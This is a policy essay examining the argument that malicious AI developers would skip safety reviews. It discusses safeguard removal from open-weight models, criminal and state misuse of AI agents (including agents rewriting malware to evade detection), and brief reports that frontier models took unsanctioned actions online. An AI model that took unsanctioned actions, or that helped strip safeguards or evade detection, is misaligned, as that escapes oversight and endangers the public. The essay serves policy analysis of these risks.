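# Would a Malicious AI Developer Skip Safety Testing, and What Would That Mean for Safety Reviews?

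## What is the argument about malicious developers?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models usually test them for dangerous abilities before release, and some governments now request or require such tests. A common objection is that someone who builds AI to do harm will skip the safety tests and refuse any review, and will use the time saved to gain on more careful developers. On this view, safety reviews restrain only well-meaning organisations and miss the people the public has most reason to fear.

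The argument, which sounds close to common sense when put this way, combines several claims about how people behave, how long testing takes and whom a rule can reach. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

### Testing, review, safeguards and release

*Safety testing* means measuring whether a model can do dangerous things, whether it behaves as its developer intended, and how well it resists misuse. A tester might ask a model to help break into a computer network, or try to trick it into answering a request it should refuse. Testing produces information, which doesn't prevent any harm until someone acts on it.

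In a *safety review*, the developer or an outsider then judges whether the test results justify further training, use or release. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a strict version, in which a company must argue convincingly that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. In looser versions, the company's own staff decide, or a government agency reviews the models that companies choose to submit.

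A reviewer also looks at *safeguards*, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests: refusals trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users' accounts. Safeguards can fail after the review. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a company that trains its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and someone else then overrides that training. The paper uses the term *downstream developer* for anyone who modifies a model that another organisation built.

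How easily a downstream developer can do this depends on how the model is *released*. A company can keep a model on its own servers and sell access to it, or offer it to a few selected users before releasing it to the public. It can also publish an *open-weight model*, whose numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The company then has much less control over what others do with the model.

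### Malicious, reckless and well-meaning developers

A *malicious developer* trains or modifies an AI model to harm others, or to gain by harming them. A clear example is a group that wants a chemical weapon and retrains a downloaded model until it stops refusing to discuss one.

A *reckless developer* intends no harm but skips tests or safeguards to save time or money, or because it doubts the risk. For example, a firm might retrain a model on harmless customer records and sell it without checking it. Williams and colleagues cite research in which benign, commonly used training data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, so the firm may unknowingly be selling a model more dangerous than the one it started with.

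A *well-meaning developer* intends no harm and is willing to spend time and money to prevent it. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Its competitor OpenAI said it would do the same. This willingness does not make a company's models safe. The technology site Gizmodo reported in 2026 that the British government's AI Security Institute had found that new models from both companies took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

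Outsiders can see a developer's intent and care only indirectly. A developer can also change groups, such as when a careful company comes under commercial pressure and starts to cut its tests.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. A malicious developer would skip safety testing and safety review.
2. Skipping them saves time.
3. The time saved matters to who reaches dangerous capabilities first.
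4. Reviews bind only those who accept them.

The opening premise combines testing and review, although they serve different people. Developers learn from testing what they have built, while a review informs other people and gives them a chance to object. A developer with a plan to hide has an obvious reason to avoid review, but it is less obvious that they would want to remain ignorant of how the model behaves.

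The time a developer saves by skipping safety testing is an empirical question, and it will differ between a company that trains a model from scratch and a person who alters a finished one. How much the saving matters depends on the *lead*, the time by which one developer reaches a given capability before another. As an invented example, suppose testing takes a careful developer two months and a malicious one skips it. A careful developer with a twelve-month lead would still finish ten months earlier, but with a one-month lead it would finish a month later.

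Treating AI development as a race also assumes that developers make progress independently. Westover points out that bad actors could steal a company's algorithmic advances and use them even if the company never released, or never built, a dangerous model. When that happens, a careful developer's progress also speeds up malicious developers, so its lead over them is worth less than it appears.

The premise that reviews bind only willing developers accurately describes some current arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which the US government reviews unreleased models, and Gizmodo noted that the whole process is voluntary. By contrast, Williams and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them. Defenders of the premise can answer that a legal duty means little to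 someone already prepared to break the law. But they would have to show that enforcement fails for AI in particular, since laws in other fields are enforced against many unwilling people.

### Two conclusions

People draw two conclusions from these premises, and often move from the first to the second without saying so. The weaker conclusion is that reviews do nothing about the developers people fear most. The stronger one is that reviews do harm, because they slow down careful developers while malicious ones carry on.

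The weak conclusion needs only the claims that malicious developers avoid review and that nobody can make them undergo it, so it would stand even if a full set of tests took one afternoon. A version of it appeared in 2026 in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece against an AI treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that there were five recognised nuclear states when that treaty began, that four more countries have since acquired the bomb, and that states with "more malign intentions", such as North Korea and Pakistan, were not deterred. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty. The piece itself credits American power with keeping most allies from building them, so some states were restrained, even if a treaty was not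 the main reason.

The strong conclusion requires all four premises, plus a comparison that none of them establishes. The harm from slowing careful developers must exceed the harm that reviews prevent, including accidents with those developers' own models. A malicious developer that skips every review keeps the same schedule whether or not reviews exist. Abolishing reviews would therefore change only the careful developers' schedules, so the benefit depends on how long testing delays them and what they would do with the time saved. Finishing first protects people only if the developer, or someone it supplies, uses the lead to prepare defences.

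The paper *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* contains a brief version of the strong conclusion: companies that favour safety would give "the 'bad guys' more advantage" and might compromise on safety themselves to survive commercially. Its example is Microsoft, whose chief executive announced a race when the company launched an AI-powered search engine in February 2023. Microsoft's chatbot was threatening users shortly afterwards. But the "bad guys" in this passage are companies in a hurry, reckless at worst, and the paper uses their advantage to argue for regulation that binds everyone. The strong conclusion also resembles the political claim that a country which slows down gives its lead to rivals.

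### Futility and perversity

Both conclusions take forms that are much older than AI. The economist Albert Hirschman (1988) studied recurring objections to social and political reform since the French Revolution in his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a draft of the opening chapter of his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). The weak conclusion about reviews is an example of what he called the *futility* thesis, that the attempt at change will leave everything important as it was. The strong conclusion is an example of the *perversity* thesis, that the attempt will bring about the opposite of what its supporters want. (His third thesis, *jeopardy*, is that a reform does too much harm because it endangers some earlier achievement.)

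The debate over gun control is similar. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, writing on Hirschman in The New York Review of Books, observed that opponents of gun restrictions claim both that the restrictions will increase violence and that they will have essentially no effect. In the argument about AI, the malicious developer takes the place of the armed criminal.

Hirschman thought it was hard to argue both that a reform will backfire and that it will do nothing, and he noted that the two arguments generally come from different critics. A single critic of AI safety reviews can make both, by arguing that reviews slow down careful developers and have no effect on malicious ones. But a critic who argues this concedes that reviews change what careful developers do, and a review strict enough to delay a release may also be strict enough to catch a serious fault in it.

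Hirschman's evidence led him to doubt that truly perverse effects are common. Compulsory seatbelts may make some drivers less vigilant and so cause some accidents, but he considered it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise. More often, he thought, a side effect reduces a measure's benefit without eliminating it. He reasoned partly that policy-making is repetitive, so officials notice and correct measures that backfire. That is less reassuring for AI if the feared event is a single catastrophe, which may leave little opportunity for correction.

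Rules can backfire, and whether they do can depend on their details. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, describes an argument by Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes about pension plans that enrol employees automatically. More people take part, but many stay at a default contribution of 3 per cent when they would have chosen a higher one, so total savings can fall. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a comparable effect in a mathematical model of two profit-seeking AI developers who share the revenue from one technology. Under some divisions of the revenue, a weak minimum standard leads one developer to cut its investment in safety, and the technology ends up less safe than it would be without regulation. But for every division of the revenue there is also a pair of standards, set slightly above what each developer would have chosen unregulated, that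 makes the technology safer and leaves both better off, because each is willing to do more if it can be sure that the other will. The model shows that safety rules can backfire, but it doesn't show that they do so by helping malicious developers, since neither developer in it is malicious.

Hirschman did not think that naming an argument refuted it. In a later article in The American Prospect, he advised reformers to take all three objections seriously, and recalled a memorandum about a plan to collect child support by withholding absent fathers' wages. The memorandum gave a long list of the ways fathers might respond, from taking undeclared jobs to moving to another state under a new identity. Hirschman commented that we learn very little about how often such reactions will happen by imagining them. Similarly, we can easily imagine a malicious developer who evades review, but that does not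 show how many such developers there are or how far they would get.

### An early statement, from 2016

In *Unethical Research* (2016), Federico Pistono, an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made several of the argument's assumptions explicit. They followed the practice in computer security of publishing on attacks as well as defences, and asked how someone might create a malevolent AI on purpose. They kept to general principles and withheld details that would be useful to wrongdoers.

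Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of actors who might want such a system. The list includes militaries seeking dominance, governments seeking to control people, corporations trying to destroy competitors by illegal means, hackers, criminals, doomsday cults, psychopaths who want a place in the history books, and unethical AI safety researchers who might build a problematic system to justify their own funding. Pistono and Yampolskiy say that these actors would differ in competence and success, but they do not estimate how many would try. Not all the entries involve malice. For example, "AI risk deniers", who ignore caution because they want to demonstrate that there is no danger, are reckless developers in the sense used here.

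They remark that a designer could take the safety measures recommended for advanced AI projects and do the reverse, which "would in many cases lead to a purposefully dangerous system". This is an early form of the premise that malicious developers skip testing, but it establishes less, because a system that is dangerous to everyone may be useless to a military or a criminal who needs it to follow orders.

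Pistono and Yampolskiy also discuss an oversight board of experts who would examine each research proposal and decide whether it might lead to artificial general intelligence, a system able to solve problems in any domain. They argue that a group trying to build a malevolent AI would improve its chances by preventing a global board from forming, either by raising public doubt about the danger or by persuading a country to stay out of the relevant treaty. This is in tension with the claim that reviews bind only those who accept them, because malicious developers would gain nothing by preventing a board that could not constrain them. However, Pistono and Yampolskiy expect that at least one country would stay out of the treaty, and a developer based there would be beyond the board's reach.

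Their paper does mention deployment without testing, but in a list of errors that they attribute to designers who are ill-informed and "not purposefully malevolent". The list also includes giving a system unlimited access to personal information, setting it goals whose side effects nobody has examined, and putting it in charge of critical infrastructure. Microsoft caused harm without malice that same year. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), it launched a chatbot called Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline 16 hours later. Whatever checks the company had made beforehand, they had not prepared Tay for members of the public who set out to teach it abuse. Yampolskiy's summary for general readers, The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*, ranks deliberate design as the most dangerous route to harmful AI, partly because a system built with bad intent is just as likely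 to contain all the ordinary engineering mistakes. An untested model is therefore poor evidence of its maker's motives, since either a criminal or a company running late for a product launch may have released it.

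## Who are the malicious developers, and what do they build?

Someone who wants to do harm with AI can train a new model, alter a model that another organisation trained, or use an existing model as it is. These options differ enormously in cost. Someone who only uses a model is not a developer and has no safety tests to skip, so the argument about malicious developers does not apply to them.

### What it costs to train or alter a model

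Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, staff who know how to use them, and a lot of electricity. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of chip time to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 open-weight model that has since fallen well behind the frontier. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $60 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments.

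Some individual stages of AI development now take more resources than most groups have. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper said that the best current methods of training a model to refuse harmful requests usually take over a million hours of chip time, or more than 114 years on a single chip. A malicious developer could skip this stage but would still have to pay for the others.

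Altering a finished model is cheap by comparison. Casper estimated that retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards or strengthen its harmful abilities would cost hundreds of dollars, or at most a few thousand. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 was enough to remove the safeguards (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, May 2026).

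Removing safeguards only exposes abilities the model already has. To teach it something new and dangerous, a developer also needs suitable data and someone who can judge whether the model's answers are correct.

### Criminals

Anthropic runs its Claude models on servers where it can monitor accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) details malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those behind them included criminals out for money, suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so these cases don't show what typical misuse looks like.

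Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters carried out several of the thefts. The group is known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents, models set up to carry out long tasks with little supervision, did nearly all the work. The criminals also stole the digital keys that give companies access to AI models, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They built a good deal of software around Claude, including a system for harvesting passwords and a shop for stolen payment cards, but they did not train Claude itself.

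The criminals in these cases didn't need to be experts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how they coordinate AI agents, no longer for their technical skill. Chinese undergraduates ran one of the operations that CyberScoop highlighted from the September report, a workshop for producing software exploits.

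Criminals also sell chatbots to one another. WormGPT appeared on hacking forums in 2023, and its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had released two years earlier. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that two later chatbots sold under the WormGPT name ran on Grok and Mixtral, models from the companies xAI and Mistral. The one that used Grok appeared to be a wrapper, meaning that the seller added some instructions to customers' questions and passed them on to a commercial model that xAI still controlled.

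### Terrorist groups

The evidence on terrorist groups also points to commercial chatbots. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, draws on its author's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. It reports that the group had used major frontier systems since 2023, and that members asked the chatbots how to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal and learn from failed attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." Outsiders can't easily check these recollections, but unlike Anthropic's cases, they don't depend on an AI company noticing the misuse.

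Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, identified 30 terrorist plots that AI assisted, with a combined death toll above 70, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). In one of them, a car bomb killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. The plotters' engineer had researched explosives with ChatGPT, but also with ordinary YouTube videos. The death toll doesn't measure how many people would have lived if the plotters had had no access to AI.

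A group that can get what it needs from a commercial chatbot has little reason to develop a model. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically favoured cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt, and that many anticipated AI threats remain hypothetical. Judging by the Boko Haram interviews, some of these threats have already materialised, but they fit the historical pattern because chatbots are cheap and easy to use. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software.

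### States and insiders

A wealthy state could train, alter or use a model, but some state-linked groups also rely on commercial ones. Anthropic's September report describes hackers whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. They went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Houthis in Yemen used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write guidance software for a rocket, which would otherwise have required a software engineer.

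Anthropic can only report on people who use Claude. It would not see state hackers running a model on the state's own computers, or a criminal running an open-weight model at home. Its cases therefore show that many capable and malicious groups depend on commercial models, but they don't show what share of all such groups do.

Insiders at legitimate companies have access to models that other malicious actors would have to build or steal. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that many AI laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up, which left them vulnerable to insiders, outside intruders and undetected break-ins. An employee could hardly train a new frontier model in secret, because training would use too many of the company's chips. It would be far easier to copy an existing model's weights or alter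 the model on the company's own machines.

An insider who steals a model may get one that the employer has already tested. But the stolen weights would come without many of the model's safeguards, such as input filters and account monitoring, because these run on the company's servers.

### Models stripped of their safeguards

Malicious developers are most likely to be people who alter open-weight models. Free tools have made this quick. In May 2026 the Financial Times used one to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The tool's creator said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

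Removing a model's safeguards greatly changes what it will answer. In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* described tests in which Tech Against Terrorism gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 for safety before its safeguards were removed and about 3 after. Every model altered in this way failed the test, whereas open-weight models in general scored about as well as closed ones. Many of the original developers had evidently given their models working safeguards, which other people then removed.

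The scores measure whether a model provides what someone asks for. Tech Against Terrorism itself pointed out that this does not show whether a person could act on the answer. A small model may comply with a request but get the chemistry wrong. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using such models.

Counts of stripped models vary with what people count:

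| Source | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| WXXI News, from NPR, May 2026 | Models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, altered by one popular method | Over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024 |
| The Irish Times, from the Financial Times, May 2026 | Models made with one free tool since its release in 2025 | Over 3,500, with 13 million downloads |
| CBS News, from Tech Against Terrorism, September 2026 | Hugging Face repositories that advertise a model as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |
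| Harvard Gazette, from Casper, October 2026 | Uncensored models that a keyword search on Hugging Face turns up | 15,000 |

The number of these models is still rising. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 on Hugging Face by searching for the method whose models NPR had counted in May. These figures overstate the number of separate developers, because one person can upload many models and several people can strip the same one. The download figure comes from the tool's creator, and one user may account for many downloads.

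Most importantly, the counts don't measure intent. NPR found people who used stripped models to generate pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with one, and a cybercrime forum where one user recommended the free tool to another who wanted to make scam calls. It also noted legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The tool's creator objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable and says unrestricted models should not be available only to the powerful. By his own account, he doesn't intend to harm others, so he isn't a malicious developer as defined here, although malicious developers can use his work.

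A malicious person may not need to alter a model, because someone else has usually done so already. Tech Against Terrorism found that versions of popular open-weight models with their safeguards removed appear online less than three days after release. The person who downloads one is again a user, and the developer who removed the safeguards may never learn what that person does with it.

### How a first major attack might happen

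*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

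In his Harvard Gazette interview, Casper said that a major attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. These thresholds are similar to those in some laws on frontier AI.

An attacker using a closed model would trick it into giving help that its safeguards should have blocked. Casper thinks developers already know how to make this difficult. In addition to the usual refusals and monitoring, they can filter dangerous research out of the training data. In his view, a model with all of these protections is very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly secure, so the mistake would be not using them.

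An attacker could use an open-weight model as published, alter it, or download a version that someone else has altered. Developers have fewer reliable safeguards for open-weight models, and distributors play a larger part because sites such as Hugging Face make altered versions easy to find. Casper describes governments' task as making catastrophic incidents rarer and easier to endure.

None of these routes requires the attacker to train a frontier model. If Casper is right, the first major attack will probably depend on decisions by a company that had no part in the plot.

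Casper acknowledges that there is little evidence for parts of this forecast. Nobody has yet carried out a major AI-assisted biological or chemical attack, and researchers publish less about those risks than about hacking. The prediction about open-weight models will be easier to check in the case of cyberattacks. He estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, so he expects an open-weight model to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

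### Suppliers who do not share the aim

Malicious developers who alter models depend on others to publish capable ones. A reckless developer is an obvious source, and critics see the Chinese company Z.ai as one because of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it released in June 2026.

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in capability, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the riskiest ones.

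Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) support the finding on capability. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking that the institute had tested. On narrow hacking tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was less critical of the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 than SaferAI was. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it tested, but might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models. The two organisations may have reached different results because they set different tasks. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

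The quality of the original safeguards therefore matters little to a malicious developer. Stronger refusals in GLM-5.2 would have added perhaps an afternoon's work, but such a person would have had nowhere near the resources to train the hacking ability that Z.ai gave the model. If Z.ai was reckless, it was mainly in publishing the weights of a model this capable, and the weak refusals made that only slightly worse.

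It is also unclear whether the label fits the company. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that two months later, Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks may be too short, but a company that didn't care about the risk would have had no reason to wait.

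Malicious developers also get models from more careful developers. Google told the Financial Times that its open models undergo rigorous safety evaluations before launch, but the free tool still defeated Gemma 4's safeguards in only 90 minutes. *Guardrails Under Test*, another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, concludes that people can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model, so publishing one may be irreversible. A well-meaning developer that runs all the usual tests can therefore still provide what a malicious developer needs.

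### A model that someone else could have reviewed

The typical malicious developer starts from a model that a company trained at great expense. That company can be identified and contacted, and it usually has customers. A reviewer could have examined its model before anyone altered it. The argument assumes instead that the malicious developer works alone from beginning to end, with no point at which a reviewer could step in.

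A malicious developer who strips safeguards from open-weight models can't begin until a company publishes one. If the company spends two extra weeks on testing, as Z.ai did, the malicious developer also waits two extra weeks, and skipping their own tests won't recover that time. How far they lag behind the frontier depends mostly on how soon companies publish capable models.

A review of the original model, however, would have to test what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards. A reviewer who checked only whether the model refused harmful requests would have approved Llama 3.1 8B, with its score of 97. Even a good review would come too late for the thousands of stripped models already online, since nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

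The main exception is a state with its own chips and staff. Chinese companies already train models close to the frontier. According to CBS News, Moonshot concedes that its Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but says it outperforms some frontier models in certain categories. This shows that the means to train such models exist outside the United States, not that Moonshot intends harm. A government that controls such companies could train a model for attacks on other countries without involving any outside company that a reviewer could examine.

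Even developers with these resources may copy other developers' models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, another Chinese company, of copying its models through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic competes with both companies, so it has an interest in making this accusation. If the accusation is correct, limits on who can use the best American models would slow some well-funded developers as well as poor ones.

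Only a few states could train a frontier model alone, so they make up a tiny share of potential malicious developers. But they could account for a much larger share of the danger, because one government with a frontier model and a professional hacking service could do more damage than thousands of people with altered copies of a small, outdated model.

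## Which tests would a malicious developer skip, and which would it keep?

The argument's first premise is that a malicious developer would skip safety testing. Developers test models for their own sake as well as the public's, so to judge this premise we need to ask whom each test protects. A criminal may not care who suffers from his hacking tool, but he still loses money if it crashes halfway through a theft or leads the police to him.

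### Six questions about a model

The most basic test is whether a model works, for example whether it can break into the kind of network its developer wants to attack. Developers also want to know whether the model obeys them, including when they tell it to stop. Before release, they can run it on isolated computers to test whether it finds a way out.

The other questions mostly concern other people. Two are whether the model refuses requests for help with a crime and whether it harms bystanders, who are neither its users nor its targets. The third, which is about review rather than testing, is whether anyone outside the organisation will see the results.

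The table applies these questions to three invented developers. Its entries are based only on what each developer would have reason to do.

| Question | Whom the answer mainly protects | Criminal seeking profit | State seeking power | Group seeking mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model work? | The builder | Keeps the test | Keeps the test | Keeps the test, but may do it badly |
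| Does it obey its builder? | The builder, and sometimes everyone else | Keeps the test, but tolerates some failures | Keeps the test | Depends on the plan |
| Can its builder contain it during development? | The builder first, then everyone else | Keeps a basic check | Keeps the test | May skip it |
| Does it refuse to help others do harm? | Potential victims | Skips it, or checks that the refusals are gone | Skips it, or checks that the refusals are gone | Skips it, or checks that the refusals are gone |
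| Does it harm bystanders? | Bystanders | Skips it, unless the harm would attract the police | Skips it, unless it fears retaliation or legal trouble | Skips it |
| Will an outsider see the results? | The public | Avoids this | Avoids this, but may hold a secret review of its own | Avoids this |

All three developers need a model that works. The criminal can test his by using it, since he loses little when a theft fails. The state has more reason to test beforehand, because a failed attack can reveal a method that took years to prepare. The group may get only one attempt before the police arrive, so it has a strong reason to test, but it may not have anyone who knows how.

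The criminal cares about obedience only as far as it affects his income. He can tolerate an agent that occasionally deletes the files he meant to hold for ransom if most attacks succeed. A state that uses AI for surveillance or to run weapons has much more to lose if the model fails to follow an order or follows someone else's. The group needs a model that answers its questions accurately if it plans to make a particular weapon, but if it would welcome any catastrophe, it could release a model without caring whether the model obeyed.

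A developer that wants an obedient model may still fail to get one. Well-meaning companies lost control of AI agents in 2026, and a malicious developer could too, even if it ran all the same tests.

Containment failures usually affect the builder first. An agent that escapes from a state's laboratory may reach the state's own networks before anyone else's, and one that escapes from a criminal's computer may draw attention to him. However, a criminal who alters a small model at home may think a basic check is enough, and a group whose members expect to die anyway may not care about containment. But many violent groups do care about accidents to their own people. A former Boko Haram commander valued chatbots for their accuracy because trial and error could kill.

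None of the three has any use for a model that refuses requests. A criminal who sells a chatbot to other criminals would lose customers each time it refused. A state might worry that a thief or a rebel could use its model, but it would more likely restrict access to the model than train it to refuse unauthorized users. All three might still run an ordinary safety test that measures refusals, because a developer who removes a model's safeguards needs to know whether the removal worked, and a low refusal rate would suggest that it had.

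The criminal or the state has reason to limit harm to bystanders only if other people can notice the harm and respond. The criminal may want to avoid shutting down a hospital because the police would look harder for him. The state may fear retaliation, or have lawyers who insist on limits. A group that wants to kill as many people as possible has no such reason, because it doesn't regard anyone as a bystander.

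All three would hide their results from outsiders. Pistono and Yampolskiy expect that people building a malevolent AI would keep their code closed so that no one could screen or monitor their work. They also argue that closed software is more prone to security flaws than software whose code anyone can inspect. If they are right, a malicious developer that hides from reviewers also hides from people who might have found its mistakes. A state can reduce this problem by having one of its agencies secretly check another's work.

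### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Companies test whether a model can break into networks or help make weapons because they treat a high score as a warning. A malicious developer has reason to run the same tests, but would hope for a high score.

Suppose a model completes 40 out of 50 hacking tasks. A careful company might respond by delaying the release or adding safeguards, while a criminal might respond by choosing a target. We call this a safety test because of how careful developers use the result, so we shouldn't expect malicious developers to skip it just because of its name.

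A malicious developer may even test more persistently than an ordinary company. When a model scores low on hacking, a company that wants to launch on time has little commercial reason to keep looking. Someone who wants a hacking tool might remove the model's refusals, give it better software or retrain it, then test it again. They could end up knowing more about its most dangerous abilities than the company that trained it. A company's low score is therefore strong evidence only if its testers tried as hard to raise it as a malicious person would.

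A malicious developer would usually test fewer abilities than a safety reviewer. Someone who wants to steal passwords doesn't need to know whether the model understands viruses. A reviewer still has to test for that, because the next person to get hold of the model may want to use it for something else.

Malicious developers may not need to run some of the tests themselves, because others publish results they can use. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was good at hacking and refused nothing. Those results were useful to regulators, but they also helped criminals choose which model to download. This is a drawback of publishing such results, although criminals could learn much the same thing by trying the model themselves.

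How easily a malicious developer could test its model for a dangerous ability depends on the ability. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, often within minutes. Advice about a biological weapon is much harder to check, because non-experts can find a wrong answer as convincing as a right one. A group seeking mass destruction may therefore be the least able to test its model, even though it may have the most reason to.

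### Criminals who paid for testing

Malicious AI developers rarely describe how they test their models, but prosecutors and researchers have learned a lot about how people tested other harmful things.

Some criminals pay to test their malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes a website that Ruslans Bondars ran from Riga from at least 2009 until 2016, where hackers could find out whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. The site had at least thousands of users. One tested the malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from shops across the United States, a theft that cost one retailer about $292 million. Another developed Citadel, which infected over 11 million computers, and connected Scan4you directly to it so that Citadel's users could scan their malware without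 visiting the site.

Legitimate scanning services did much the same job, but they warned users that they shared information about uploaded files with antivirus companies. Scan4you promised not to share anything. As the table predicts for the criminal, its customers paid for testing but chose a service that would keep the results from the people who could protect their victims.

The Scan4you case does not show how many hackers test their malware, since those who don't would not be among the site's customers. It applies best to AI tests that are equally quick and clear. The suspected Russian hackers in Anthropic's September report used essentially the same test when they had AI agents rewrite their malware until security software missed it. Finding out whether an AI agent will obey instructions over several days takes far more work, and the case provides little evidence about whether a criminal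 would make that effort.

### Two attacks that states built

States have treated bystanders very differently. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged nearly a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. No government has officially admitted to making it. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack*, Clarke, who advised three American presidents on counterterrorism, said he thought the United States was responsible and that Israel might have provided a place to test the worm.

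Clarke's main reason was that the worm seemed to him like the work of Washington lawyers. It checked four things about the computer and its attached equipment before doing any damage, and he believed only Natanz would pass all four checks. It also had an expiry date. According to Federal News Network's *Stuxnet ‘responsible’ cyber attack*, the top lawyer at US Cyber Command saw a "conscientious effort" to limit collateral damage and called the attack a model of responsible conduct.

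The limits only partly worked. Stuxnet spread to thousands of computers around the world, although Clarke said that it did no damage to them because they failed its checks. He suspected that the expiry date had not worked on machines with pirated software, whose owners often set the clock wrong. A commentary from ABC News (2011) suggested instead that the designers had taken the limits less seriously than the attack. Both explanations are guesses. The expiry date eventually had some effect. Lemos (2012), in *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware*, reported that the worm stopped spreading through USB sticks on 24 June 2012. By then it had been circulating for about two years, and Clarke pointed out that anyone with a copy could study and alter it.

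Stuxnet is therefore a partial exception to the claim that malicious developers drop protection for bystanders. Its makers intended to damage other people's property, although their defenders would say they were preventing a war or a nuclear weapon. The makers may also have limited the damage for selfish reasons, since a worm that breaks machines everywhere is easier to discover. This kind of precision would take more testing with an AI agent, which chooses many of its own steps. Stuxnet's makers could write down four conditions in advance, but an AI agent's builder would have to test how it behaved in a wide range of situations.

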